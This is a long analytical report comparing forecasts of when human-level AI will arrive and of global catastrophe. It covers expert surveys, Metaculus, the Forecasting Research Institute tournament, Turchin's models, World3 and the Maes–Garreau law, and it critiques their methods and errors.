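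The institute also ran a tournament in 2022, best known for its estimates of human extinction. Participants also estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100, which puts their median in the late 2070s. Experts gave 45.5% by 2050. By 2026, the superforecasters on the panel put the overall chance at about 40% by 2047, roughly double the earlier figure, while the experts' 40% by 2050 was no higher than before. The panel was forecasting a different event, and only 12 to 15 experts answered in 2022, so the experts' apparent lack of movement means little, but the superforecasters' shift is too large to dismiss. They had made their last updates in the tournament in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

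The best evidence that individuals are changing their minds comes from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

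### Metaculus and its two questions

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so its dates are more current than a survey's. For "weakly general" AI, a single program must pass a fairly simple Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university admissions test) and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. The community's median date for this has moved in both directions:

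| Forecast made | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |

The 2023 value comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). The August 2025 value comes from a copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which also gave a 25% chance of the event happening by 9 January 2026. Although AI systems improved greatly over the next eleven months, the median date moved sixteen months later.

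The most likely reason is that the question requires someone to show publicly that a single program can pass all of the tests, including a video game that customers don't need it to play. Most of the tests look easy for the systems of 2026. As the abilities become common, the date depends increasingly on whether anyone runs the tests rather than on progress in AI.

The question about the first "general" AI system has harder criteria. The program has to pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it. It also has to assemble a complicated model car and score highly on academic and programming questions. The median forecast was September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and October 2032 in July. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses the same criteria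 and shows 2036. It had few traders and reports an expected date, or average. A small chance of a date in the 2080s or 2090s makes an average later but hardly affects a median.

### Who answers

AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. Removing people it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Its *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for invitation lists longer than 20,000.

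A low response rate distorts the median only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. To limit this, AI Impacts pays respondents and describes the subject in its invitation only as the future of AI progress. When it compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023, it found that researchers who had done their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI earlier. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because they now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts takes its addresses. If they share their employers' expectations of early HLMI, the survey's median is later than the whole profession's would be. This effect is probably much smaller than the 56-year difference between the two wordings.

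### The spread behind a median

For *2022 AI expert survey results*, AI Impacts plotted the curves fitted to individual respondents' forecasts. The curves cover almost the whole chart, so nearly any combination of year and probability roughly matches some researcher's view. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A larger panel would measure the average opinion more precisely but would not reduce either kind of variation.

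A median of 2045 can even come from a group in which hardly anyone expects AI around 2045. In this invented panel of 100 forecasters, each person is certain that AI will arrive within one of three periods and considers every year of that period equally likely:

| Period | Forecasters | Average chance for each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2035 | 45 | 5% |
| 2036–2055 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 2056–2105 | 45 | 0.9% |

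The average chance reaches 50% at the end of 2045, but the years around that median are the least likely of all. The eleven years from 2040 to 2050 have a combined chance of only 5.5%, so a planner who prepared for 2045 would almost certainly be far too early or far too late.

Such a median is also unstable. If six people moved from the last group to the first, it would jump to 2035, and if six moved the other way, it would jump to 2056. Real respondents' answers are spread more evenly, so their median is steadier. Still, the median can shift by a decade between two surveys without most researchers changing their forecasts by that much.

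### Forecasts that have come due

None of the long-range median forecasts has a track record yet. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. All five had shortened their estimates of the time until AGI, but none seemed especially reliable. 80,000 Hours concluded that the forecasts neither show that AGI will arrive before 2030 nor rule it out.

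Experts have often underestimated AI progress in the nearer term. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance, and specialists in the field an 8.6% chance, of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

In the spring 2026 survey, the panel's experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the best systems of late 2026 complete week-long tasks half the time, as The Information's figures suggest, their 80% horizon is about 13 hours by Ord's rule, already past the eight hours that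 both groups forecast. The institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

These misses are a reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, but not by any definite amount. The panel's definition of AGI requires more than doing well on tests, and the records from OpenAI and Google show how far performance on real work can lag behind test scores. Metaculus users erred in the opposite direction. In July 2023 they expected weakly general AI by January 2026, and six months after that date they still thought it was two years away.

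## Forecasts of catastrophe and collapse

Surveys and forecasting platforms estimate when AI will be able to do particular things. Forecasting a catastrophe also requires judging whether people will come to harm once a technology makes that harm possible, and no past event of this size offers a guide. Turchin avoids this difficulty by estimating when a catastrophe will become possible, without predicting whether it will happen.

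### Turchin's earliest date

Turchin wrote his article at the end of 2018, and the journal *Futures* published it in 2019 as *Assessing the Future Plausibility of Catastrophically Dangerous AI*. Reviewers had advised him to remove the specific dates because a near date might encourage governments to pursue AI capabilities. By 2021 he thought this concern was outdated, since states had already committed to AI and other people had published similar forecasts. He reissued the article with dates and a blunter title.

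Turchin wants preparations complete by the time the risk reaches 5%, well before the median date. He bases this threshold on a comparison with nuclear war, whose probability he puts at about 1% a year. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, the chance of human-level AI at first rises at a rate close to that, about 1.25 percentage points a year, so he thinks AI deserves a similar effort at prevention. At that rate the chance reaches 5% around 2022 and 10% around 2025, although the survey's median date is 2061.

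Turchin treats killing everyone as a computational task that gets easier as people develop more powerful tools, especially in biotechnology. By his definition, AI becomes dangerous when its rising ability meets the falling difficulty of this task, even if it is less versatile than a person. The definition includes an otherwise harmless program that only answers questions, if a reckless person could use the answers to build a weapon that could kill everyone. An AI that plans for a nuclear-armed state would not have to escape, since its owners would already supply it with data, money and weapons.

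This gives a crossing date, like Kurzweil's comparison of computers with brains, but nobody has measured either of the two quantities that are supposed to cross. Turchin therefore estimates the date from indirect evidence:

| Evidence | Target or assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | Before 2018 |
| Size of language networks | 100 trillion connections, as in a brain | 2024 |
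| Size of image-recognition networks | The same | Mid-2030s |
| 2016 survey | 10% chance of human-level AI | About 2025 |
| Nuclear arms race | Four to six years from the start of a race in 2017 | Early 2020s |
| Growth in the number of researchers | A century of research compressed into 10–15 years | 2022–2027 |

He also uses forecasts of hyperbolic growth and an argument about his own place in the history of AI research. He concludes that the earliest date is around 2025 and widens this to "before 2030" to allow for error.

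By the time Turchin wrote, the hardware evidence could no longer be used to predict a date. Published estimates of the brain's computing power range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ calculations per second. Turchin says it is safer to plan for the lowest tenth of these estimates, but the figure he uses, 10¹⁶, is the bottom of the range given for the median. The supercomputer Summit exceeded even this figure twentyfold in 2018. He reasonably concludes that the main obstacle is now the quality of the algorithms.

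Extrapolating from network size gives two dates a decade apart because language models grew faster than image-recognition networks. Language models went from 110 million adjustable connections in June 2018 to 530 billion in October 2021. Turchin assumes slower growth after that, tenfold a year, which gives 100 trillion in 2024. The best image-recognition networks grew only 50 to 250 times in eight years. He also cites a calculation by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that human-level performance would take 2.2 million times the computation of GPT-3. If computation doubled every 3.4 months, that much would be available in 2027. Turchin objects that it would cost over a trillion dollars at 2021 prices, so he expects it to become affordable only in the 2030s. His evidence on language models therefore supports dates both before and after 2030.

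The comparison with the arms race has fared worst. Turchin likens 2017 to 1939, when Einstein and other scientists warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. The first bomb followed six years later, so Turchin expected military-grade AI, and universal AI capable of a chain reaction of self-improvement, in the early 2020s. No such chain reaction took place. A single historical case could not establish how long AI would take, and the physicists of 1939 already knew which reaction they needed. In his 2021 update, Turchin concedes that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, failed.

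The 10% is his judgement of what these strands jointly suggest, not a figure calculated from them, and he admits that the probability is hard to quantify. As an alternative, he assigns dangerous AI before 2030 to the "yellow level" of a colour-coded risk scale that he published with David Denkenberger in 2018.

The forecast of "before 2030" should be attributed to Turchin alone. He is the article's only author, though he thanks Denkenberger for "a lot of work to improve this article". Turchin and Denkenberger also wrote a 2018 classification of AI catastrophes, which distinguishes several dozen ways in which AI could cause a global disaster. The article draws on it for risks such as failures of military AI and terrorists' use of narrow systems. Their joint works provide categories and a way of communicating risk.

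His 10% is the chance that AI *could* cause a catastrophe by 2030, not the chance that it will. He points out that global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. His indirect evidence does not address how often a dangerous capability leads to disaster.

### A date from one's place in history

Turchin bases his most speculative date on a formula that the astrophysicist Richard Gott published in 1993 for predicting how long something will last from how long it has lasted so far. This method requires no data about what AI can do.

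Suppose an observer encounters a process at a random moment in its life. There is a 50% chance that the moment falls in the second half, and in that case the future will be shorter than the past. More generally, if the process has lasted A years, the chance that it will end within the next x years is

P = x / (A + x)

Turchin dates the beginning of AI research to 1951 and made his observation in 2018, when the field was 67 years old. The chance that human-level AI has been created reaches 50% after another 67 years, in 2085.

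This treats every year of AI research as equally likely to contain the observer. But the field has grown enormously, so a randomly chosen researcher is much more likely to work in a recent year than in the 1950s. Turchin roughly corrects for this by dividing the 67 years by ten, because the number of researchers had recently grown tenfold, and gets about seven years, or 2025.

A more careful version of the argument counts people instead of years. A random member of the whole series has a 50% chance of being in its second half, which would mean that fewer people are still to come than have already joined. If the total doubles every d years, the median date for the end of the series is therefore always d years away. Turchin suggests a doubling time of five to ten years for the people who think about such arguments. The next table applies this range from 2018.

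| Chance that AI has arrived | Counting years | People double every 5 years | People double every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2025 | 2019 | 2020 |
| 50% | 2085 | 2023 | 2028 |
| 90% | 2621 | 2035 | 2051 |

Turchin published only one of the figures in this table, 2085. The first row shows that his emphasis on early dates doesn't depend on the weighting, because the unweighted formula already gives a 10% chance by 2025. Any forecast that starts now and spreads its probability widely will reach 10% fairly soon.

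The argument has some logic. If everyone in the history of AI research made the weighted calculation, and the number of people grew steadily until AI arrived, half of them would find that AI arrived by their median date. Most of those who were right would live near the end, when there were the most people. Everyone in the earlier generations would be wrong, and people cannot tell from the calculation which generation they belong to. Someone using the same doubling time in 1990 would have expected AI by 2000 at the latest. Repeating the calculation in 2026 gives 2031 to 2036 with the weighting and 2101 without it.

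The date also depends on which people the observer counts. By Turchin's figures, the number of AI researchers grows tenfold in a decade, doubling every three years, which gives a median date of 2021. Counting people interested in arguments of this kind instead gives a later date. There is no evident reason to prefer either group, or to leave out programmers and journalists.

Philosophers have long used similar reasoning, known as the doomsday argument, to estimate how long humanity will survive. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found that people using the argument reached very different conclusions. One version gives less than a 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. The three researchers rate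 the method "Very Low" for rigour, for handling uncertainty and for practical use, but think it may help people choose a starting probability before they consider the evidence. For AI there is now a great deal of evidence, from time horizons to company records, so the starting point should matter little.

### A model of rapidly rising risk

A second work by Turchin, with Justin Shovelain, deals with the step from capability to disaster. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, in a world of exponentially growing technologies, start with n groups that all have access to some dangerous technology. Each has a small probability p of causing a global catastrophe in any year. Humanity survives T years only if none of the groups does so in any of them, so the probability of catastrophe is

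P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

With 100 groups and a p of 1 in 100,000, the risk is about 0.1% a year. The cumulative risk reaches 10% after about a century and 95% after about 3,000 years.

The number of groups will not stay constant if the technology gets cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin assume that it grows exponentially, n(t) = a·e^(kt), where a is the number at the start. The exponent then has to add up the groups of every year:

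P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n(0) + n(1) + … + n(T))

As long as the risk of catastrophe is small, it grows exponentially, as does the total in the exponent. Later, the probability of survival shrinks as an exponential of an exponential, so the authors call the process double exponential. In their example, catastrophe goes from improbable to nearly certain in about ten years, a period they call the "dangerous decade" and think could begin in the 2020s.

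The calculation behind the example contains two mistakes, and both make the catastrophe come sooner. First, the authors plotted a simpler formula, with T·n(T) in the exponent, which treats every past year as if it had as many groups as the final year. This is why the growing number of groups cannot simply be put into the first equation, a question one author raised in a note in the draft. Second, they meant the number of groups to double every two years, but their growth factor of e^(0.5t) doubles it every 1.4 years.

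The table compares their results with a corrected calculation. Both versions start with a single group in 2010 and a p of 1 in 100,000.

| Year | Shovelain and Turchin's probability | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 2024 | 14% | 0.4% |
| 2026 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 2030 | 98.7% | 3.4% |
| 2035 | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 2040 | Almost 100% | 67% |

The corrections move the year in which the probability passes 50% from about 2027 to about 2039. The calendar years are arbitrary, so 2039 is not a forecast. The paper gives its years "for illustration only", and neither the starting year nor the value of p comes from data.

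The length of the dangerous period is less arbitrary. For the probability to rise from 10% to 90%, the total in the exponent has to grow 22-fold, which takes four and a half doublings whatever the values of p and a. With a doubling time of two years, that is nine years, so the "dangerous decade" still holds after the corrections. But according to the paper, halving the price of a device roughly triples the number of people who can afford it, because wealth is unevenly distributed. If prices halve every two years, the period shrinks to less than six years.

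Shovelain and Turchin regard it as a strength that the result is not very sensitive to p. A tenfold change in p moves the curve by five years in their version, and by almost seven with the intended doubling time. The shift is much larger if p is uncertain by many factors of ten. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza will start a pandemic, which differ by more than seven orders of magnitude although they come from the same simple model. An error of that size in p would move the dangerous decade by more than 46 years.

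The authors also consider a technology that becomes more dangerous as well as cheaper. They assume that p grows double exponentially, which makes catastrophe certain within a single two-year doubling. But their formula gives a value of p above 1 after about three years, an impossible probability. If p doubled every two years, as the number of groups does, the rise from 10% to 90% would take four and a half years.

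A deeper problem is that the equations leave out defence. The paper gives computer viruses as an example of rapid growth, from about one new virus a year to a million pieces of malicious software a day in the 2010s. But the damage did not grow in proportion, because people developed antivirus programs, repaired security holes and made backups, so the example also counts against a constant p. Defending against a virus that infects people may be much harder, but a model without defence will always predict catastrophe if growth continues.

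Shovelain and Turchin describe one way the process could stop. Smaller disasters are probably more frequent than large ones, and one of them might halt technological progress before extinction becomes possible. It might also lead governments to build a worldwide system for controlling dangerous technology. When their draft appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, Turchin said that work on it had stopped in 2018. He now thinks AI and warfare with billions of drones outweigh the other risks, but he still believes that accumulated risk grows faster than exponentially.

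### The Limits to Growth

The best-known forecast of collapse, *The Limits to Growth*, is based on World3, a computer model of population, industry, food, services, resources and pollution. Meadows, Randers and Meadows, three of the original authors, explain in a synopsis of their 30-year update that the model uses system dynamics, a method in which quantities such as factories or people accumulate and decline over time, and each affects how fast the others change.

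Industrial growth feeds itself in the model, because factories make the machines for more factories. Several processes work against this. Machines wear out, and as the richest deposits of ore and fuel run out, a growing share of industry has to work on extracting what is left. A simplified equation for the growth rate of industrial capital shows how growth turns into decline:

growth rate = s(1 − f)/v − 1/L

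Here s is the share of output that goes into new capital, f is the share of capital needed to obtain resources, v is the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and L is how many years capital lasts. With illustrative values of s = 0.3, v = 3 and L = 14, capital grows by 2.9% a year if obtaining resources takes no capital. When it takes 29% of capital, growth stops. At 50%, capital shrinks by about 2% a year.

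In World3's standard run, this decline spreads to agriculture and health care, which need fertiliser, fuel and medicines from industry. Food runs short, death rates rise and population falls. Delays make the decline worse because pollution takes years to harm crops and people, and a young population keeps growing long after families become smaller. The world therefore overshoots what it can sustain before growth slows.

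The time axis on the 1972 book's graphs was deliberately vague, because the graphs were meant to show a pattern, not predict a year. Later readers took dates from the curves anyway. According to Resilience, industrial output in the standard run starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

Graham Turner, an Australian researcher, compared the standard run with later data and found a good fit. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the exercise with newer data and four of the model's scenarios. This time two scenarios other than the standard run fitted best, and growth stops in both within about a decade. One assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a moderate decline. The other assumes more natural resources than the standard run and ends in collapse. In that scenario, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast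 global collapse*, industry keeps growing for longer and produces so much pollution, including greenhouse gases, that harvests and human health fail.

The good fits are weak evidence for a collapse. In her article for the Club of Rome, which commissioned the 1972 study, Herrington notes that several variables differ significantly between the scenarios only after 2020, so she could not tell the moderate decline from the sharp one. Even the stable-world scenario, which fitted worst, was seldom far from the data. Before a turning point, a model in which growth ends and one in which it continues can match the same record almost equally well.

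In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) adjusted the model's inputs to match the data better. The adjusted model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. Some of the largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution takes effect and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. In the simplified equation, if capital lasts 20 years instead of 14, growth stops only when obtaining resources takes up 50% of capital instead of 29%. A modest change to the lifetime of capital, which is hard to measure, can therefore postpone the collapse until resources are scarce enough to take up that larger share.

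The recalibrated dates are already in doubt. *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* compares the new curve for industrial output with motor vehicle production. The curve implies a significant slump by 2025, but vehicle production did not follow it. One industry does not represent the whole economy, but world output has also kept growing at around 3% a year.

Population is a clearer test. About 130 million people are still born each year, and fewer than half as many die. For the population to start declining in the mid-2030s, deaths would have to more than double within a decade, births would have to fall by more than half, or both would have to change a great deal. In World3's standard run, the population declines because deaths rise, whereas the UN projects a peak because families are getting smaller. Deaths have not begun to rise at anything like the required rate.

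Economists objected from the start that the model has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so users economise, recycle and look for substitutes, and mining companies search for new deposits. This is a strong objection to the standard run, in which scarce resources cause the collapse. It is weaker for pollution, because a factory that emits carbon dioxide often pays nothing for the harm. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding Global Systems Today* that the available data do not allow an easy assessment of non-renewable resources or persistent pollution, the quantities that matter most. The model is more convincing as an explanation of how growth can overshoot than as a forecast of when collapse would occur.

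### Probabilities of catastrophe and extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked for probabilities. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, who worked in teams from June to October. They counted an event as a catastrophe if more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and as extinction if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar and the institute summarise the median answers:

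| Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from any cause, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

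Experts across all fields gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The typical participant thought a catastrophe this century was unlikely, and the forecasts have no median date because both probabilities are well below 50%.

The period from 2030 to 2050 stands out slightly. AI experts' probability of an AI catastrophe rises by about 0.23 percentage points a year in those two decades, compared with 0.14 in the following half-century. For superforecasters, the figures are 0.036 and 0.028, but their probability of extinction from AI rises faster after 2050. These differences are small and come from subtracting medians that may belong to different people, so they hardly amount to a forecast that the period will be unusually dangerous.

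Participants also estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters who answered raised their estimate from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Both groups therefore thought that humanity would very probably survive its arrival. On that view, even a reliable date for human-level AI would not provide a date for a catastrophe.

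Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the two sides did little to change each other's views over months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. It is hard to say which side to trust more. The superforecasters' good record covers only events within a year or two. They underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to expect advanced AI sooner than they did, but is little evidence about whether such AI would kill people. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, so they were not a neutral sample.

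Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, 912 college graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100. The institute then showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal attributes this to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to numbers they have just seen or are used to. Percentages bring to mind values between 1 and 99, while odds bring to mind lotteries. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but nobody had tested them.

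Applying Turchin's 5% threshold to these probabilities gives planning dates. The AI experts' forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI reaches 5% in 2050, while the superforecasters' forecast stays below 5% this century. The superforecasters' forecast for a catastrophe from any cause reaches 5% around 2060. Turchin's own date is decades earlier because he applies the threshold to AI becoming able to cause a catastrophe, rather than to the catastrophe itself.

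## How forecasters choose dates, and how past dates fared

Forecasters may also agree because they choose dates in similar ways. If people tend to place great changes within their own lifetime, or a couple of decades ahead, their dates will cluster even if no evidence supports those years.

### The Maes–Garreau law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". Some of her male colleagues expected people to live forever by copying their minds into computers. Maes had collected as many public predictions of this as she could find and compared each predicted date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched in every case.

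Kevin Kelly, an editor of the magazine *Wired*, turned the observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it partly after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly also applied the law to a whole generation. Most baby boomers will have died by 2040, and he wrote that people expected the singularity, a desktop computer as powerful as a brain and the peak of world population around the same time. The UN now projects that the population will peak in the 2080s, well beyond the baby boomers' lifetime.

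The evidence for the law was poor from the start. Maes did not write up her talk or keep her data. Kelly compiled a new list with a researcher's help, but only half of the predictions on it fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming everyone lived to 100. The list also reduced careful statements to single years. It gave 2004 for the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond, and 2070 for the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500 years".

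Maes and Kelly made slightly different claims. Maes found that predicted dates fell close to the end of the predictor's life, which would be a striking pattern if it held up. Kelly's law is much easier to satisfy, because any date in the next sixty years would fit it for a forty-year-old who hopes to reach 100.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the stronger claim on a larger collection of predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched literature published since 1950 for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. The forecasts often differed by fifty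 years.

Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after it, about 17% would fall that close, so there is little sign that they cluster around that point.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between forecasters' ages and how many years away they put AI. If everyone named the year of their eightieth birthday, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a thirty-year-old would put AI fifty years away and a sixty-year-old would put it twenty years away.

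*The Maes-Garreau Law*, a separate article by AI Impacts, concludes that the law probably fails for human-level AI but might hold for events that would save the predictor from dying. Kurzweil's forecasts are consistent with this. He has kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI, but he has pushed back his date for when medicine will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected this within ten years, but by 2016 he had moved the deadline to 2029.

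Armstrong and Sotala found more support for another suspicion, that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date makes a forecaster's work seem important, and nobody can check it soon. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, far more than a ten-year band would contain if the dates were spread evenly over a century. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that forecasters prefer such dates.

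They also reported that experts and non-experts gave almost identical forecasts, and people have often cited this as proof that expertise is useless for predicting when AI will arrive. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column apparently recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so it did not separate experts from non-experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Schmidhuber all appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field. The table adds AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general AI.

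| Forecasters | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups differ, though they are small, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. People with careers in general AI or futurism favor dates in the next couple of decades most strongly. One likely reason is that people who already expect fast progress are more likely to choose these careers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* estimates that this biases expert forecasts by decades.

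AI Impacts also removed survey results, duplicates, statements that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. This left 65 predictions. It then recorded the year by which each one implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, and the median was 2037. The true median belief is probably earlier, because someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 may also think it will exist by 2040.

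Armstrong and Sotala had good reason to distrust expert dates even without the faulty comparison. Research on expertise finds that people develop sound judgement on tasks they repeat often, with quick feedback on their mistakes. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and most forecasters retire before they learn whether they were right. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons get quicker feedback, because they can check their predictions against new measurements every few months.

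### Two decades from any starting point

A forecaster who looks 15 to 25 years ahead from a year between 2010 and 2025 will name a date between 2025 and 2050, whatever the method. If the starting years and the number of years ahead are both spread evenly over those ranges, eleven out of twelve dates fall in 2030 or later. The habit of looking 15 to 25 years ahead would therefore be enough to produce many forecasts for 2030 to 2050. Between 1960 and 1975, the same habit would have produced forecasts for 1975 to 2000.

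Some evidence suggests that predicted dates for AI move later as time passes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares statements made before and after 2000 and finds that forecasters in both periods placed AI about equally far ahead. In the six oldest statements, all from before 1980, forecasters expected AI in less than thirty years.

According to a half-serious rule named after the writer Charles Platt, every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Scott Alexander discusses it in *Biological Anchors* (2022), noting that Moravec's 1988 forecast put AI 22 years away, in 2010, and Cotra's put it 32 years away, in 2052. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on AI Impacts' data. A line fitted to all the predictions matched the rule badly, and the match improved only after he dropped every date beyond 2100, which left a median of 25 years. Dropping the longest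 forecasts was bound to lower the median, so the improved match is only weak support for the rule.

A constant horizon is not necessarily a mistake either. Suppose AI depends on a single discovery that has a 3% chance of happening in any year. The median date is then about 23 years away, whether the forecast is made in 1960 or 2020. This reasoning does not apply to forecasters who expect AI to arrive when computing power reaches a fixed level, because their horizon should shrink by one year every year.

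The fifteen forecasts in the table at the start of the report have these horizons:

| Years ahead | Forecasts |
|---|---|
| Under 15 | Panov (1), Metaculus (6), Turchin (at most 9), Korotayev (9 and 11) |
| 15 to 25 | Vinge (24, to the middle of his range), Kurzweil's human-level AI (24), AI Impacts' 2023 survey (24) |
| 26 to 40 | Roodman (27), Taagepera (29), Schmidhuber (33), Kurzweil's singularity (40) |
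| Over 40 | Johansen and Sornette (51), von Foerster (66), *The Limits to Growth* (about 78) |

Only three of the fifteen dates fit the supposed habit. The survey's date is the only one that fits among the five that fall clearly between 2030 and 2050. A looser habit of naming a year within the next generation or so would cover four of those five, but a habit that broad is hard to distinguish from an honest guess.

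Kurzweil does not fit Platt's rule over time. In 2024 he repeated his earlier dates, which by then put human-level AI only five years away and the singularity 21 years away. Other forecasts looked much further ahead from the start. In 1950 Alan Turing expected machines to pass his test in fifty years. In a 1972 poll of more than sixty specialists, described by AI Impacts, respondents split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. A 2005 survey of 26 technology experts gave a median date of 2085 for AI that could replicate the functions of a human brain.

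### Dates that disappear and windows drawn late

People who compile forecasts usually leave out dates that have passed, because they no longer seem relevant. This alone can make the remaining forecasts cluster in the near future. Suppose that in every year from 1960 to 2025 one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in forty. These 198 forecasts cover the years from 1970 to 2065, and 43 of them, or 22%, fall between 2030 and 2050. By the end of 2026, 131 have expired. The same 43 make up 64% of the 67 that remain, even though the forecasters never converged on a date.

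The same example shows a flaw in another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. They found that 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same horizons as the whole collection, and they inferred that current forecasts probably contain the same errors. But only forecasts with short horizons can fail soon, so these are overrepresented among the failures. In the example, ten-year forecasts are a third of all forecasts but 44% of the failures. AI Impacts points out that if failed and total predictions look alike in such a collection, old and new predictions must differ, so the resemblance is not evidence that people have kept making the same mistake.

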